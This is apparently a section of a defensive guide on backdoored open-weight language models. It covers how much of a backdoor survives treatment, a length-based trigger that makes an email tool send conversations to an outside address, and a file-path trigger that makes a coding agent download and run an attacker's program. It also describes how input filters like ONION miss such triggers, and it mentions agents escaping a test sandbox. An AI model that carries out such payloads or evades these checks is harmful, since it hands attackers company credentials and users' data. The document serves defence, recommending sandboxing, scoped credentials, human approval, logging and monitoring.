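A single score such as fidelity can hide the risk that matters most to a user. Two of Iwahana and colleagues' results show this when their helpfulness scores are used to measure ability. For one Mistral model, attack success fell from 78 per cent to zero and helpfulness fell from 4.63 to 4.04, for a fidelity of 0.87. For one Llama model, attack success fell from 93 to 7 per cent and helpfulness rose slightly, for a fidelity of 0.96. The Llama model scores higher even though its backdoor still works sometimes.

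Even a small remaining success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the payload appears 7 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$
1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 52\%
$$

At 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63 per cent chance.

The researchers in these experiments could measure what remained of the backdoor because they knew its trigger, but a downloader treating an unknown backdoor cannot. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing even a known backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved scientific problem. They think treatment can make a backdoor less dangerous but cannot guarantee that it is entirely gone.

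### Official guidance on using such models

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the responsibility falls on whoever runs the model. A company that offers a model only through its own service can monitor use and withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model or monitor them all centrally. If researchers discovered a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, its publisher could remove the download page, but existing copies would keep running until their owners replaced them.

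Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems. Because no single safeguard is enough, they advise combining checks on data and provenance with filters on inputs and outputs, ordinary computer security, and continuous monitoring for unusual behaviour. This advice comes from the US intelligence agency that ran TrojAI and is based on the programme's results.

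In April 2024, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which gives similar advice. It recommends that organisations inspect an imported model in a separate, secure environment before running it in their normal working environment. Neither document offers a test that could certify a model as free of backdoors.

### Testing the version that will run

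Fine-tuning and quantisation can change or activate a backdoor, so the user should test the exact version that will go into service. The test should cover the final weights, including any adapter, in their final format, along with the chat template, system prompt and tools that the model will use. If the user records a hash of each file at the time of the test, they can confirm later that the files have not changed. The user should test again after any deliberate change.

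Wen and colleagues' length trigger shows why it matters how a model is deployed. The trigger requires a long enough input, but the user doesn't have to type anything unusual. The system prompt and earlier messages count towards the length, so a test with short, isolated questions might never reach the threshold. In one experiment, the payload was a request to an email tool to send the conversation to an outside address. The model produced a correct request in 1 per cent of trials with conversations below 500 tokens, 37 per cent between 500 and 700, and 75 per cent above 700.

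BAIT, one of the detectors that Microsoft compared with its own scanner, did not find the length triggers. Wen and colleagues suggest giving the model similar prompts of different lengths and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. This takes little work, but the tester has to think of length as a possible trigger, and the next attack may use another property that nobody has thought to vary.

The isolated computer used for the test should hold only invented data. It should also block outgoing connections except those the test requires, because an agent can run commands that try to reach other computers. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026, but it still stops simple payloads.

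### The same backdoor in a classifier and a coding agent

Suppose two companies download the same model and fail to detect its backdoor. The trigger is a certain file path, and the payload is a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. One company uses the model to sort customers' messages into "billing", "technical" and "other". The second uses it as a coding agent that can run commands, reach the internet and use a developer's credentials (passwords and keys to the company's systems).

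Assume, for illustration, that each model handles 1,000 requests a day, that one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and that the payload then appears 10 per cent of the time. Each model will produce the payload, on average,

$$
1{,}000 \times 365 \times 0.0001 \times 0.1 = 3.65 \text{ times a year}
$$

The chance that it happens at least once in a year is 1 − *e*<sup>−3.65</sup>, or about 97 per cent.

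In the first company, the software accepts only the three labels, so it rejects the command and passes the message to a member of staff. The backdoor takes up a few minutes of staff time a year. In the second company, the agent runs the command. The attacker's program can then read the credentials, alter the company's code and enter any system the developer can enter. The attacker needs to succeed only once, and may still have access long after the company has deleted the model.

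The second company can greatly reduce this risk without finding the backdoor. It can run the agent on a temporary computer that connects only to an approved source of software, so the agent cannot download the attacker's program. It can give the agent credentials that work for only one project and expire after an hour. It can also require a person to approve the agent's changes to the code. The agent might still write insecure code, but the attacker could no longer take over the computer with one command.

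Even a classifier can do harm. If it decides which emails are safe, a wrong label can let a fraudulent message through, as in the *BadSeek* demonstration. The possible harm depends on which actions automatically follow the model's answer.

### Checking actions and keeping records

Rules about what a model may do can work even if nobody knows the trigger. The email attack by Wen and colleagues would fail if the company's software let the agent send email only to addresses inside the company. They note that the attack becomes less direct if a person has to confirm each action. Confirmation works best for a few important actions, since a person approving hundreds of routine ones will soon stop reading them.

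Generated code needs the same checks as code from an unknown contributor. Reviewers should check everything the model added, not just whether it solved the problem, because the backdoored models in Mada's experiment repaired every flaw correctly and then inserted an extra line. Automatic code checkers find many known kinds of flaw but may miss one specific to the program. If another AI model reviews the code, it should preferably come from a different developer, since a copy of the same model would have the same backdoor.

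Input filters are less dependable. The ONION filter deletes words that look out of place, because one of them may be a trigger. When Wen and colleagues tested it against a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, the attack still succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time at the filter's most aggressive setting. The small reduction occurred because the deletions shortened the inputs, not because ONION detected the trigger. The deletions would also damage some ordinary messages.

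Logs help when these checks fail. The company should record the model's full input, including the system prompt and earlier messages, along with its output, every tool call and the model's version. If something goes wrong, investigators can run the same input again and, with enough harmful cases, try to reconstruct the trigger rule as Kaneko describes. The logs may contain customers' data and passwords, so the company should protect them strictly and limit how long it keeps them.

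Monitoring may even reveal a backdoor before an attacker uses it. On one set of prompts without the trigger, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models still produced the malicious command in up to six of every 10,000 samples (0.06 per cent), while the clean models never did. An alert for any attempt by an agent to download a program from an unfamiliar address would catch the command. But on another set of prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced it, so a long period without alerts would not show that a model is clean.
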